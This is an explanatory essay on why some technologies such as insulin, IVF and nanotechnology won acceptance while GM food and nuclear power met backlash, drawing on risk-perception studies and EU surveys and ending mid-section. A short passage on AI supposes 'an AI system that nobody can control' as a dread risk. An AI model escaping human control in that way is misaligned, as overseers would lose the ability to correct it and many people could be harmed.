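# Why some controversial technologies won public acceptance and others met lasting backlash, and what this suggests for AI regulation

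## What acceptance and backlash mean, and which technologies are compared

Some inventions that frightened people when they were new, such as vaccination and in vitro fertilisation, are now ordinary. Others, such as nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, met opposition that slowed or stopped them for decades. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have proposed several explanations: how much people gain personally, who vouches for the technology, whether something goes badly wrong, how early governments write rules, and how well opponents organise. The question matters again because governments are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), which also frightens many people.

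Gene splicing has met with both acceptance and backlash. Until the early 1980s, nearly all the insulin that people with diabetes used came from slaughtered pigs and cattle. In October 1982, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin that the drug company Eli Lilly made in bacteria. According to Junod (2007), the agency's historian, it has since almost completely replaced animal insulin. The method is transgenesis, the transfer of genes from one organism into another. To make insulin, scientists put human genetic sequences into a microorganism (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

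Plant breeders also moved genes between organisms. When their crops reached Europe in the 1990s, critics called them "Frankenstein foods", as the technology scholar Andrew Maynard recalls in *Frankenstein foods, nanotech and the trouble with communicating technology*. Some thirty years later, the European Union was still arguing over which altered plants to allow. The law described in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) makes access easier for some gene-edited plants but keeps one category of them under the existing GM rules. Patients had more to gain than shoppers did, but that is only one possible reason for the difference in acceptance.

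### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

A technology counts as accepted when companies can sell it, site it and get permits for it without opposition strong enough to stop them, even if people dislike it. Backlash is public opposition strong enough to change what companies sell, what they build or what the law allows, and it counts as lasting if it continues for a decade or more.

These definitions leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by "acceptance", which covers at least four things: what people tell pollsters, what they pay for, what a town will allow within its limits, and what the law permits. Renewable energy researchers ran into this problem early, since wind power was popular in general but hard to build in particular places, largely because of how turbines look on a landscape. *Social acceptance of renewable energy innovation*, the introduction to a set of conference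 papers from 2006, addresses the problem by separating socio-political, community and market acceptance. It puts both opinion and law under the socio-political heading, but they are worth distinguishing because a legislature can permit what most voters dislike. A later critique, *Social acceptance on energy revisited*, argues that many researchers still confuse public opinion with social acceptance, which it treats as a set of changing processes rather than positions people hold.

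Self-driving cars show how much the four can differ. The main American operator is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and is a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Public opinion of self-driving cars is poor in the United States. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in one. Familiarity is not obviously helping. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation, 2026), which draws on a yearly survey of licensed drivers who know at least something about vehicle automation, found that comfort with robotaxis fell from 2019 to 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

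Purchases moved in the opposite direction from the polls. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there and 50% more than a year earlier, according to regulator's data analysed in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard adds that the gain since the spring is modest, with weekly rides about 8% above April's peak. By September the service was open in 14 cities, according to Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. This growth does not really contradict the polls, because a fairly small group of regular customers can account for these rides while most of the country stays away. But even within one set of survey data, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of the brand worsened during 2026 while their willingness to consider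 using it rose.

Permission for driverless taxis varies by city. New York City let a pilot of eight Waymo cars expire on 31 March 2026, and the mayor did not seem eager to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). In Minneapolis, four council members proposed requiring every driverless taxi to carry a licensed human "safety monitor" paid at least the minimum wage. A Waymo manager called the proposal a "de facto ban". The ordinance reached a final council vote on 1 October, and the mayor, who was critical of it, could veto it, according to *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (MPR News, 2026). San Diego already has driverless taxis, and transport officials there want more say over them, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026), published in November.

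State law is also split. California's regulator approved a large robotaxi expansion covering 18 counties in August 2026. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a plan that would have let companies apply to run commercial robotaxis outside New York City (Bloomberg, *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026).

Taken alone, the polls would suggest that self-driving taxis are in retreat, and the ride counts that the dispute over them is settled. By the definitions above, California has accepted them for now and New York has not, though it is too early to say whether New York's resistance will last. The same caution applies to polls about AI.

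### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from nine technologies, three of which need explaining. Smallpox inoculation, the forerunner of vaccination, meant deliberately giving a healthy person a usually mild case of the disease. Recombinant DNA research is the laboratory work behind gene splicing, which began in 1973 with the first spliced organism. Nanotechnology is engineering at close to the scale of single atoms.

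| Technology | Main dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation | 1721, first trials in London and Boston | Accepted: furious opposition in Boston at first, common practice later in the century, until vaccination replaced it |
| Polio vaccine | 1955, US licence | Accepted, despite faulty batches in the first weeks |
| In vitro fertilisation | 1978, first birth | Accepted in most countries after early moral objections |
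| Recombinant DNA research | 1974, scientists' moratorium; 1975, Asilomar conference | Accepted: work resumed under official guidelines |
| GM medicine | 1982, US approval of human insulin | Accepted, with little resistance from patients |
| GM crops | 1994, first GM food on sale | Divided: accepted in much of the Americas, lasting backlash in Europe |
| Nuclear power | 1950s, first power stations | Divided: welcomed at first, then lasting backlash in Germany and elsewhere, while China keeps building |
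| Nanotechnology | Early 2000s, large public research programmes | Accepted: the backlash that its promoters expected never came |
| Self-driving cars | 2020, first driverless taxi service open to the US public | Undecided |

The three rows on gene splicing are the most valuable because the underlying science is the same in each but the outcomes differ. The nanotechnology row is the least certain. Maynard, who worked on the US government's nanotechnology programme, remembers deep concern there in 2002, when Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about nanotechnology out of control. No strong public backlash followed, which meets the definition of acceptance but may be closer to inattention. People are unlikely to fight over something they have barely heard of, and Maynard notes that a casually curious person would struggle to find clear information on what nanotechnology does.

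### What researchers have studied

The academic literature is large, but it focuses heavily on controversial technologies. Gupta, Fischer and Frewer (2012), in *Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies*, searched a database of journals for papers from 1977 to 2008 on why the public accepts or rejects technologies. They first identified ten technologies that had caused controversy, then found 292 papers on them. Genetic modification accounted for 104 of the papers and nuclear power for 49, together more than half. Another 45 were about information technology and 30 about pesticides. The remaining 64 covered nanotechnology, genomics, cloning, mobile phones, hydrogen power and radio-frequency tags.

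Next they recorded which possible influences on acceptance ("determinants", in their vocabulary) each paper dealt with. They found 31 of these and 558 mentions in all. Six of the 31 made up about 60% of the mentions:

| Determinant | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 86 |
| Trust | 63 |
| Perceived benefit | 51 |
| Knowledge | 50 |
| Individual differences | 44 |
| Attitudes | 42 |

These numbers measure how often researchers studied each factor, not how much it mattered to the public, so they don't rank causes, even though risk comes first and benefit third. Gupta and colleagues interpret the gap between risk and benefit as a sign of researchers' priorities, and they point out that nobody had systematically compared how well the different determinants predict acceptance. A factor could be decisive and still have a low count because few researchers had asked about it.

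Researchers also asked different questions about different technologies. Papers on cloning dealt with ethics, and papers on pesticides dealt with effects on health and the environment. The counts don't show whether this difference reflects what people worry about or what researchers expected them to worry about.

The review has two gaps that matter more than its counts. It covers social psychology and deliberately omits the political setting, so it offers little on who had the power to block a nuclear plant or keep a crop out of the shops. And because Gupta and colleagues looked for controversial technologies, they have almost nothing on those that came into use without a dispute. They see this as a fault of the whole field, since researchers have usually begun their studies after a product was on sale and people had started to object. Nanotechnology was an exception, because its developers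 were worried in advance. Gupta and colleagues recommend studying uncontroversial technologies to find out what drives acceptance. Vaccines and in vitro fertilisation, two of the best examples of technologies that people first feared and later treated as routine, are not among the ten reviewed.

### Why the history is weak evidence

The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown fast would study a few that had, typically Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. They noticed that all five governments had tightly controlled trade unions, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and extended the comparison to developing countries in general, including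 slow growers. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth rates. Across the wider set, which included many countries that had repressed unions and stayed poor, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was, if anything, slightly negative.

Features shared by technologies that met backlash did not necessarily cause it, because accepted technologies may share them too. Nuclear power and GM crops both involve invisible hazards and large, distant companies, and people often conclude from such cases that these features turn the public against a technology. They may, but the public accepted the polio vaccine, which also came from drug companies and carried a hazard that no parent could see.

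Choosing the nine cases at random would not fix this. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case selection techniques in case study research*, warn that a very small random sample can easily be unrepresentative. A random draw would also need a list that includes inventions that might have caused an uproar but didn't, and nobody keeps one.

Careful pairing is a better option, and some political scientists think the ban on choosing cases by outcome is too strict. *Paired comparison and theory development* argues for reconsidering it, especially where finding out what happened in each case takes a lot of research. Insulin and GM food make a good pair in that the technique is roughly the same, but they differ in much besides the outcome. Insulin treats an illness, is prescribed by doctors and replaced insulin taken from slaughtered animals. GM food was sold in supermarkets and replaced food that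 most shoppers had no complaint about. The American approval of insulin also came more than a decade before the European dispute over crops. Any of these differences, or several together, might explain the result, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

Whether a technology counts as accepted or rejected also depends on when and where it is judged. Onusseit (2023), in *Demonized inventions*, traces nuclear power in Germany from a first research reactor in 1957 through the 1960s, when it stood for cheap, clean energy and industrial revival. In 1965 it would have counted as a success. But protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl in 1975, and in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government decided to phase nuclear power out. Country matters as much as date. Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel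 about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

The history is still useful, but it calls for a stricter test than the usual one. A factor counts as an explanation only if it distinguishes the accepted cases from the rejected ones. Finding it in a rejected case is not enough, because it may have been just as common in the accepted cases. The test is rough, and Geddes grants that a simple two-way comparison cannot prove a hypothesis false, since a factor that does nothing alone may matter in combination with others. But the test still helps avoid treating a factor as an explanation because of one famous failure.

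Early fear does not explain which technologies met lasting backlash. Junod describes worries in the 1970s that spliced genes could cause uncontrollable harm to people, but recombinant DNA research went ahead. Onusseit describes the "railway sickness" that nineteenth-century Germans blamed on shaking and on speeds of up to 30 kilometres per hour. Nuclear power was warmly welcomed at first, but Germany later abandoned it.

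## How people judge the risks and the morality of a new technology

Early fear does not distinguish the technologies people accepted from those they rejected, but the kind of fear might. Cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Psychologists have spent half a century trying to explain such gaps between measured and perceived danger. Some have also studied people who object to a technology on moral grounds and say they would want it banned whatever the risks.

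### Voluntary and involuntary risk

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate people's tolerance for risk from accident records. He assumed that society arrives through trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, researchers can infer how much danger people will accept from the death rates they already live with, without asking them. This is called the method of revealed preferences.

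Starr estimated the risk of death and the monetary value of the benefit from various activities, some voluntary and others, such as using electric power, largely unavoidable. He concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit. On that rule, a technology twice as beneficial as another could be eight times as deadly (2³ = 8) and still be acceptable.

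Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, they found that accepted risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit raised the accepted risk only about three and a half times. For involuntary activities, the power was roughly six, so doubling the benefit raised the accepted risk about 64 times. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, was placed arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. The other benefit figures were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, but a different and equally reasonable calculation gave about $100.

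The two refitted curves also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on where along the curves one measures it. The famous factor of 1,000 therefore deserves little weight, although Otway and Cohen agreed that people care whether they can control or avoid a risk. Their deeper objection to the method was that accident records count actual deaths, while people accept or reject a technology according to how dangerous it seems to them.

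### Dread risk and unknown risk

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants scored each item's benefit to society, and others scored its risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky as the lowest got a 20. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if it wasn't, how many times safer it would have to be.

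In the last and most influential part of the study, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and how far skill or care can prevent harm. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

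Many of these scales overlap. If people think a hazard is new, for example, they usually also think that those exposed to it don't understand it. Factor analysis is a statistical method that combines overlapping scales into a few underlying dimensions. Here it produced two, which psychologists now call unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, its harm is delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Dread risk is high when a hazard could kill many people at once, is likely to be fatal, and causes gut-level fear. In later studies, dread risk also included lack of control.

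Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. People's ranking of the 30 risks had changed little in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83). Much the same two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales, about 80% in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Involuntary risk, Starr's concern, was associated almost entirely with the unknown dimension in 1978, but about equally with both dimensions by 2013.

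The 2013 averages for four of the items give a sense of the pattern:

| Rating | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (7 = fully involuntary) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Delayed harm (7 = delayed) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Controllable (7 = controllable) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
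| Kills many at once (7 = catastrophic) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Dread (7 = great dread) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Perceived benefit (lowest item = 10) | 58 | 60 | 44 | 70 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants rated nuclear power more than three times as risky. They did so even though they thought that harm from X-rays took longer to appear than harm from nuclear power, and that patients understood it no better. The large differences between the two were in dread and in the number of people who could die at once.

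Vaccinations are evidence against the idea that people reject what they don't understand. They scored higher than nuclear power both for delayed harm and for how little the people exposed know about the risk. Nuclear power stood out on both dimensions in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk. Across all the items in 2013, a higher score for unknown risk went with slightly lower perceived risk. This may not hold for a new technology, since everything on the list was decades old by then.

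Dread is a better predictor of public acceptance, since it separates nuclear power from vaccines, but it also fails to explain some cases. Commercial aviation ranked second of the 30 items on dread, yet people still fly. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) reports that by 1985 Slovic had found "DNA technology" to be high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread. Those ratings suggested, nearly a decade before GM food went on sale, that the technology could meet opposition. But a single score for the whole technology cannot explain why patients accepted genetically engineered insulin while European shoppers objected to GM food.

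Perceived risk and acceptance are different things. In the 2013 data, the two dimensions accounted for 60% of the variation between items in perceived risk, but only 21% of the variation in the level of risk that people would accept. Handguns had the highest perceived risk on the list, at 77, yet participants on average considered that level about right. They wanted motor vehicles, which they thought less risky, to be five to eight times safer. In 1978 people most wanted to make the riskiest items safer (a correlation of 0.66 among those who had rated risk and 0.75 among those who had rated benefit), but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link. Their sample was small and American attitudes to guns are unusual, so this may not be a lasting change. Still, people who call a technology dangerous are not necessarily asking for a law against it.

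Critics have also objected that each item's score is a mean across dozens of people, which hides their disagreements and makes the model fit better than it would for any one of them. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that their averages probably overstate how consistent people are. On a measure of agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), their participants scored 0.37 for perceived risk. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the two dimensions explain only a modest share of the differences between individuals. This matters for politics because a technology with a middling average could have either a mildly uneasy public or a small group of furious opponents.

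### The affect heuristic

The rating studies treated risk and benefit as separate judgements. In practice, risk and benefit tend to rise together, if only because people seldom tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. Yet the more useful something seems to people, the safer it often seems too. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people base both judgements on one overall feeling.

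The tendency to see riskier technologies as less beneficial is less universal than later accounts suggest. Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in 1978, and there was none in the 2013 repeat of their study. This may be because, in both studies, one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no one's liking for a technology could affect both ratings.

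Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people work out a net balance of risk and benefit, then report that balance whichever of the two they are asked about. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had unlimited time, and the others had 5.2 seconds per item. Time pressure should weaken the link between risk and benefit if it came from careful weighing, but strengthen it if it came from a quick feeling.

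Students who rated an item as more beneficial tended to rate it as less risky, and this relationship was stronger under time pressure. The correlation between benefit and risk ratings, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it. For nuclear power, it was −0.30 under time pressure and −0.07 without it.

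The same data show that averaging can make a theory look better supported than it is. When Finucane and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings for each item and then compared items, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.75 even in the group without time pressure. Much of that correlation came from near-universal agreement that cigarettes are bad and solar power is good. It is little guide to whether a person who sees more use in nuclear power than her neighbour does will also think it safer. Without time pressure, people who saw more use in it rated it hardly any safer.

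The second experiment tested whether changing people's view of a technology's risks would change their view of its benefits, and vice versa. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short passage on each technology that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated everything again. The low-risk passage on nuclear power, for instance, described its safety record and the federal inspectors on site. After students read it, average perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the passage did not mention benefits.

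Individual responses were less consistent, which shows that people don't base every judgement on a single feeling. The passages shifted the rating they were meant to change in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

The effect has held up in a much larger test. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plan in advance. The average changes on the ten-point scale were as follows:

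| What people read | Change in the rating it did not mention |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Perceived benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Perceived benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Perceived risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Perceived risk fell by 0.14 |

Only the last row contradicts the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who read that a technology has little benefit will also think it more dangerous. They came to think less of its benefits, but not to think it more dangerous. Frightening people about a product also makes it seem less useful, but persuading them that it is pointless, as a shopper might find GM tomatoes, doesn't make it seem riskier.

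Efendic and colleagues are careful about the cause, since neither their experiment nor the original measured whether feelings carried the effect from one rating to the other. Some people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Participants in both experiments also gave the second rating right after reading, so the results don't show whether a reassuring leaflet would still work a month later, let alone after an accident.

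### Moral objections

Sjöberg also complained that the standard scales left out words such as "unnatural" and "immoral", which people often use. When Gaskell and colleagues ran discussion groups in ten European countries, participants talked about dangers, including moral and democratic ones, and seldom about risk in the scientific sense of a probability. In a European survey on biotechnology, moral acceptability and usefulness both predicted support better than perceived risk did.

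A moral objection could be harder to answer than a fear. Enough reassuring studies might change the mind of someone who worries that GM food causes illness, but they don't address the belief that altering a plant's genes is wrong. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, tried to measure how many people object on moral grounds. They surveyed a sample of Americans matched to the population on gender, age and income, and found that 64% opposed genetic modification in food. Of these opponents, 71% (45% of the whole sample) said they would want it prohibited no matter how small its risks and how great its benefits.

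Scott and colleagues call opponents of GM food who refuse to consider its consequences absolutists. Absolutists were more easily disgusted in general than other respondents, and more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food. For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later surveyed 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. They found that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German opponents also refused to consider consequences. These are shares of opponents, so they do not show how many people in each country wanted a ban.

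Other psychologists doubt that the absolutism is real. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and reported that, even among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm explained 30 times more of the variation in moral judgements than disgust did. They argued that most people who say the risks are irrelevant think the risks are large. They also objected that the absolutism was hypothetical, since it came from asking people to imagine a choice. The three original researchers rejected the criticism and called the figure of 30 false. The role of disgust is also still disputed, and other critics think worry and suspicion are much more common reactions to GM food.

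The objection about hypothetical answers seems the stronger one. People can tell a survey that a product should be illegal without committing themselves to anything. GM food has been on sale in the United States since 1994 without a backlash as fierce as Europe's, which is not what one would expect if 45% of Americans really would not tolerate it on any terms. Many absolutists may not know how much of it they eat, and others may not care enough to pay for an alternative or to raise the matter with a politician. Self-driving taxis show a similar gap between what people tell pollsters and what they pay for.

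Absolutists still give anyone who organises a campaign against the technology many potential supporters, and if their stated views are even partly sincere, safety data will not win them over. But their number alone does not predict a backlash.

### When the same facts divide people

Companies and governments often respond to public unease about a technology by explaining the science. The few people who said they knew about nanotechnology were more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks, so it seemed that support would grow as more people learned about it.

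Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how people's cultural outlook affects their view of a new technology in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They measured the outlooks of a group of Americans and gave only some of them balanced information about nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits. Among those who received no information, people with different outlooks judged nanotechnology in much the same way. The same information made people who favoured free markets and traditional authority more positive, and people who favoured equality and collective responsibility more negative.

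The most likely explanation for the earlier polls is that people who already liked new technology were the first to read about nanotechnology, not that learning about it made them like it. If nanotechnology avoided a backlash because few people paid attention to it, more public debate could have divided opinion. The experiment can't show that it would have, because reading a text alone is very different from hearing one's own party or church take a position.

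### What the scales suggest about AI

AI was not among the 30 items rated in 1978 or in 2013, so those ratings are only a rough guide to how people would rate it. It would probably score high on unknown risk, since it is new and most people who use it cannot tell how it might harm them. Its dread score is harder to guess because it depends on what kind of AI people picture. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts people one at a time, and they can choose not to use it. An AI system that nobody can control sounds much more like nuclear power, an involuntary and uncontrollable risk that could kill many people at once.

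A survey that asks about "AI" as a single item would combine these, just as questions about "DNA technology" combined insulin with tomatoes. The information experiments also suggest the two pictures may affect each other. A person who finds a chatbot useful at work may come to see AI in general as safer, and a person who reads about a catastrophe may start to doubt that the chatbot is very useful. The evidence from nuclear power, gas and preservatives makes both effects plausible, but those technologies were familiar, and most people had formed their views of them long before.

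## Direct personal benefit: why engineered medicine was accepted and engineered food was not

Patients accepted engineered insulin, while European shoppers objected to GM food. A popular explanation is that patients had something to gain and shoppers did not. According to this benefit hypothesis, people tolerate a technology's risks when they or someone they know gains from it, and refuse even small risks when they see no gain. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2000) drew a similar conclusion from opinion surveys and added that moral objections can also lead people to refuse a technology.

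The hypothesis could be wrong because people might reject a product that plainly helps them or accept one that does nothing for them.

### Insulin and the first GM crops

Insulin keeps many people with diabetes alive, and the person who takes the risk of injecting it also gets the benefit. The first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and the companies that sold them seed, rather than the people who ate the food. Plant breeders designed many of these crops to resist insects or survive weedkillers, and Ruffieux (2005), in *Consumer Behaviours When Confronted with GMOs in Food*, describes their advantages as essentially agronomic. Some of the savings may have reached shoppers as lower prices, but shoppers couldn't see that on the packaging.

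The comparison makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is, though. Patients already had animal insulin, so gene splicing gave them only the new insulin's advantages over the old. If patients credited the technique with everything insulin does, shoppers could equally have credited GM maize with everything food does. Patients also had to take some kind of insulin, while shoppers could leave a tin on the shelf.

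Still, Europeans in general were much more favourable to GM medicine than to GM food. In 1999, interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people whether each of seven applications of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, found that only three combinations of answers were common. Supporters thought an application was useful and morally acceptable, whether or not they thought it risky. Opponents thought it was useless, risky and morally unacceptable.

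| Use | Supporters who saw no risk | Supporters who saw a risk | Opponents | Opponents in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM medicines | 40% | 47% | 13% | 9% |
| GM crops | 34% | 33% | 34% | 21% |
| GM food | 22% | 25% | 53% | 39% |

These percentages leave out roughly half the respondents, who skipped a question or gave a less common combination of answers. Opponents of GM food made up 53% of the remaining respondents but only 24% of everyone interviewed.

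More than half of those who supported GM medicines thought them risky, as the hypothesis predicts. But the interviewers' example was insulin, and most people do not have diabetes. Many respondents must have been thinking of a relative, or of sick people in general, so the benefit need not be strictly personal.

The results for crops and food are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Interviewers described GM crops as more resistant to insect pests, which mainly helps farmers. They described GM food as higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste, which helps whoever eats it. If consumer benefit were decisive, GM food should have been more popular than GM crops. Gaskell suggests that mad cow disease and other food scares had made people anxious about what they ate. Respondents may also have thought longer-lasting food was a trivial gain.

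### Four groups of Europeans

In a 2004 paper, Gaskell and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly, using the same 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents by whether they agreed that GM food would "bring benefits to many people" and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. They excluded anyone who was neutral or didn't know, leaving a sample of 4,524.

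| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of sample | Support GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

The sceptical group, 83% of whom opposed GM food, accounted for about three-quarters of all the opposition. But their answers cannot show whether they opposed it for its lack of benefit or its risk, because they perceived both.

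The small uninterested group is more revealing, although Gaskell and colleagues dropped it from the rest of their analysis because they thought such people probably had no real opinion. These respondents saw no risk in GM food, yet only 27% supported it. If fear were the main obstacle, most of them should have supported it. Among people who did see a risk, those who also saw a benefit were three times as likely to support GM food (52% against 17%). In this sample, believing that GM food was useful made more difference to support than believing it was safe.

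A statistical analysis of all seven uses of biotechnology gave a similar result. The researchers predicted how much each person wanted to encourage a use from that person's ratings of its usefulness, moral acceptability and risk. The standardised weights, which put the three ratings on a common scale, were between 0.5 and 0.7 for both usefulness and moral acceptability, and typically between 0.2 and 0.35 for risk. Moral acceptability therefore counted about as much as usefulness, which summaries of the benefit hypothesis tend to leave out.

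Gaskell and colleagues concluded that benefit dominates. They suggested that many people treat it as a precondition rather than just giving it more weight. If these people see no benefit, they reject the product without considering its risks. Decision theorists call such a rule lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

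The researchers found that worry about risk affected support less among people who saw no benefit. Among respondents who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, those most worried about risk scored about 0.7 points lower on support than those least worried. Among respondents who saw no benefit, the gap was only about 0.3. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for trust, scientific knowledge, gender, education and general optimism about technology.

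But the effect was small. Including it in the model raised the share of variation in support that the model explained from 27.0% to 27.3%. The effect could also arise because people who see no benefit in GM food already support it so little that worry about risk can't lower their support much further. Gaskell and colleagues call their account speculative, since they thought of it after seeing the data and had no separate measure of how much importance people gave to risk and benefit.

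The survey has a more basic limitation as a test of personal benefit, because interviewers asked whether GM food would help "many people", not the respondent. The idea that shoppers wanted something for themselves comes mainly from the researchers' discussion groups. Participants asked why anyone would alter wholesome food when the shops were already full of it. They had similar doubts about breeding pigs as organ donors, and wondered whether it would be easier to persuade more people to carry donor cards.

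### When GM food offered shoppers something

A single survey cannot show whether people disliked GM food because they thought it was useless or whether the dislike came first. The affect heuristic predicts that the dislike came first. Consistent with this, the sceptical group trusted the food industry less and was more pessimistic about technology in general than people who saw both risks and benefits.

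An experiment with plums suggests that attitudes affect how people respond to a benefit. Hingston and Noseworthy (2018), in *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to Genetically Modified Foods*, argue that people who object to GM food on moral grounds discount its benefits, and that they object less if the food looks man-made from the start. In a grocery shop, the researchers offered GM-labelled plums in artificial-looking packaging that promised "enhanced cleansing properties". All the shoppers were promised the same benefit, but 45% tried a plum when they saw the packaging before learning that the fruit was GM, compared with 27% when they learned that it was GM first.

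Other researchers and companies have tested the hypothesis by giving shoppers a reason to buy engineered food and seeing whether they did. The best commercial example is a tomato paste that Zeneca introduced in Britain in 1996 with two supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway. The labels clearly identified the tomatoes as genetically engineered, and the paste cost 20% less than the ordinary kind. According to *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000), it at first outsold conventional paste in many places, and shoppers had bought more than 1.8 million cans by early 1999.

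In August 1998, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said in a British broadcast that genetic engineering could be to blame for effects he had seen in rats fed GM potatoes. Sales fell steeply that autumn. Independent analysis later found his conclusions wrong, but both chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. A lower price had been enough to sell GM food only until the public became alarmed.

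Laboratory auctions give a better idea of how many people a lower price could win over. In *Do consumers really refuse to buy genetically modified food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004), a representative sample of French consumers tasted several products without knowing which contained GM ingredients and bid for them. They then learned more about each product and bid again. The highest bidder in such an auction pays only the second-highest bid, so participants have no reason to bid less than they think the product is worth.

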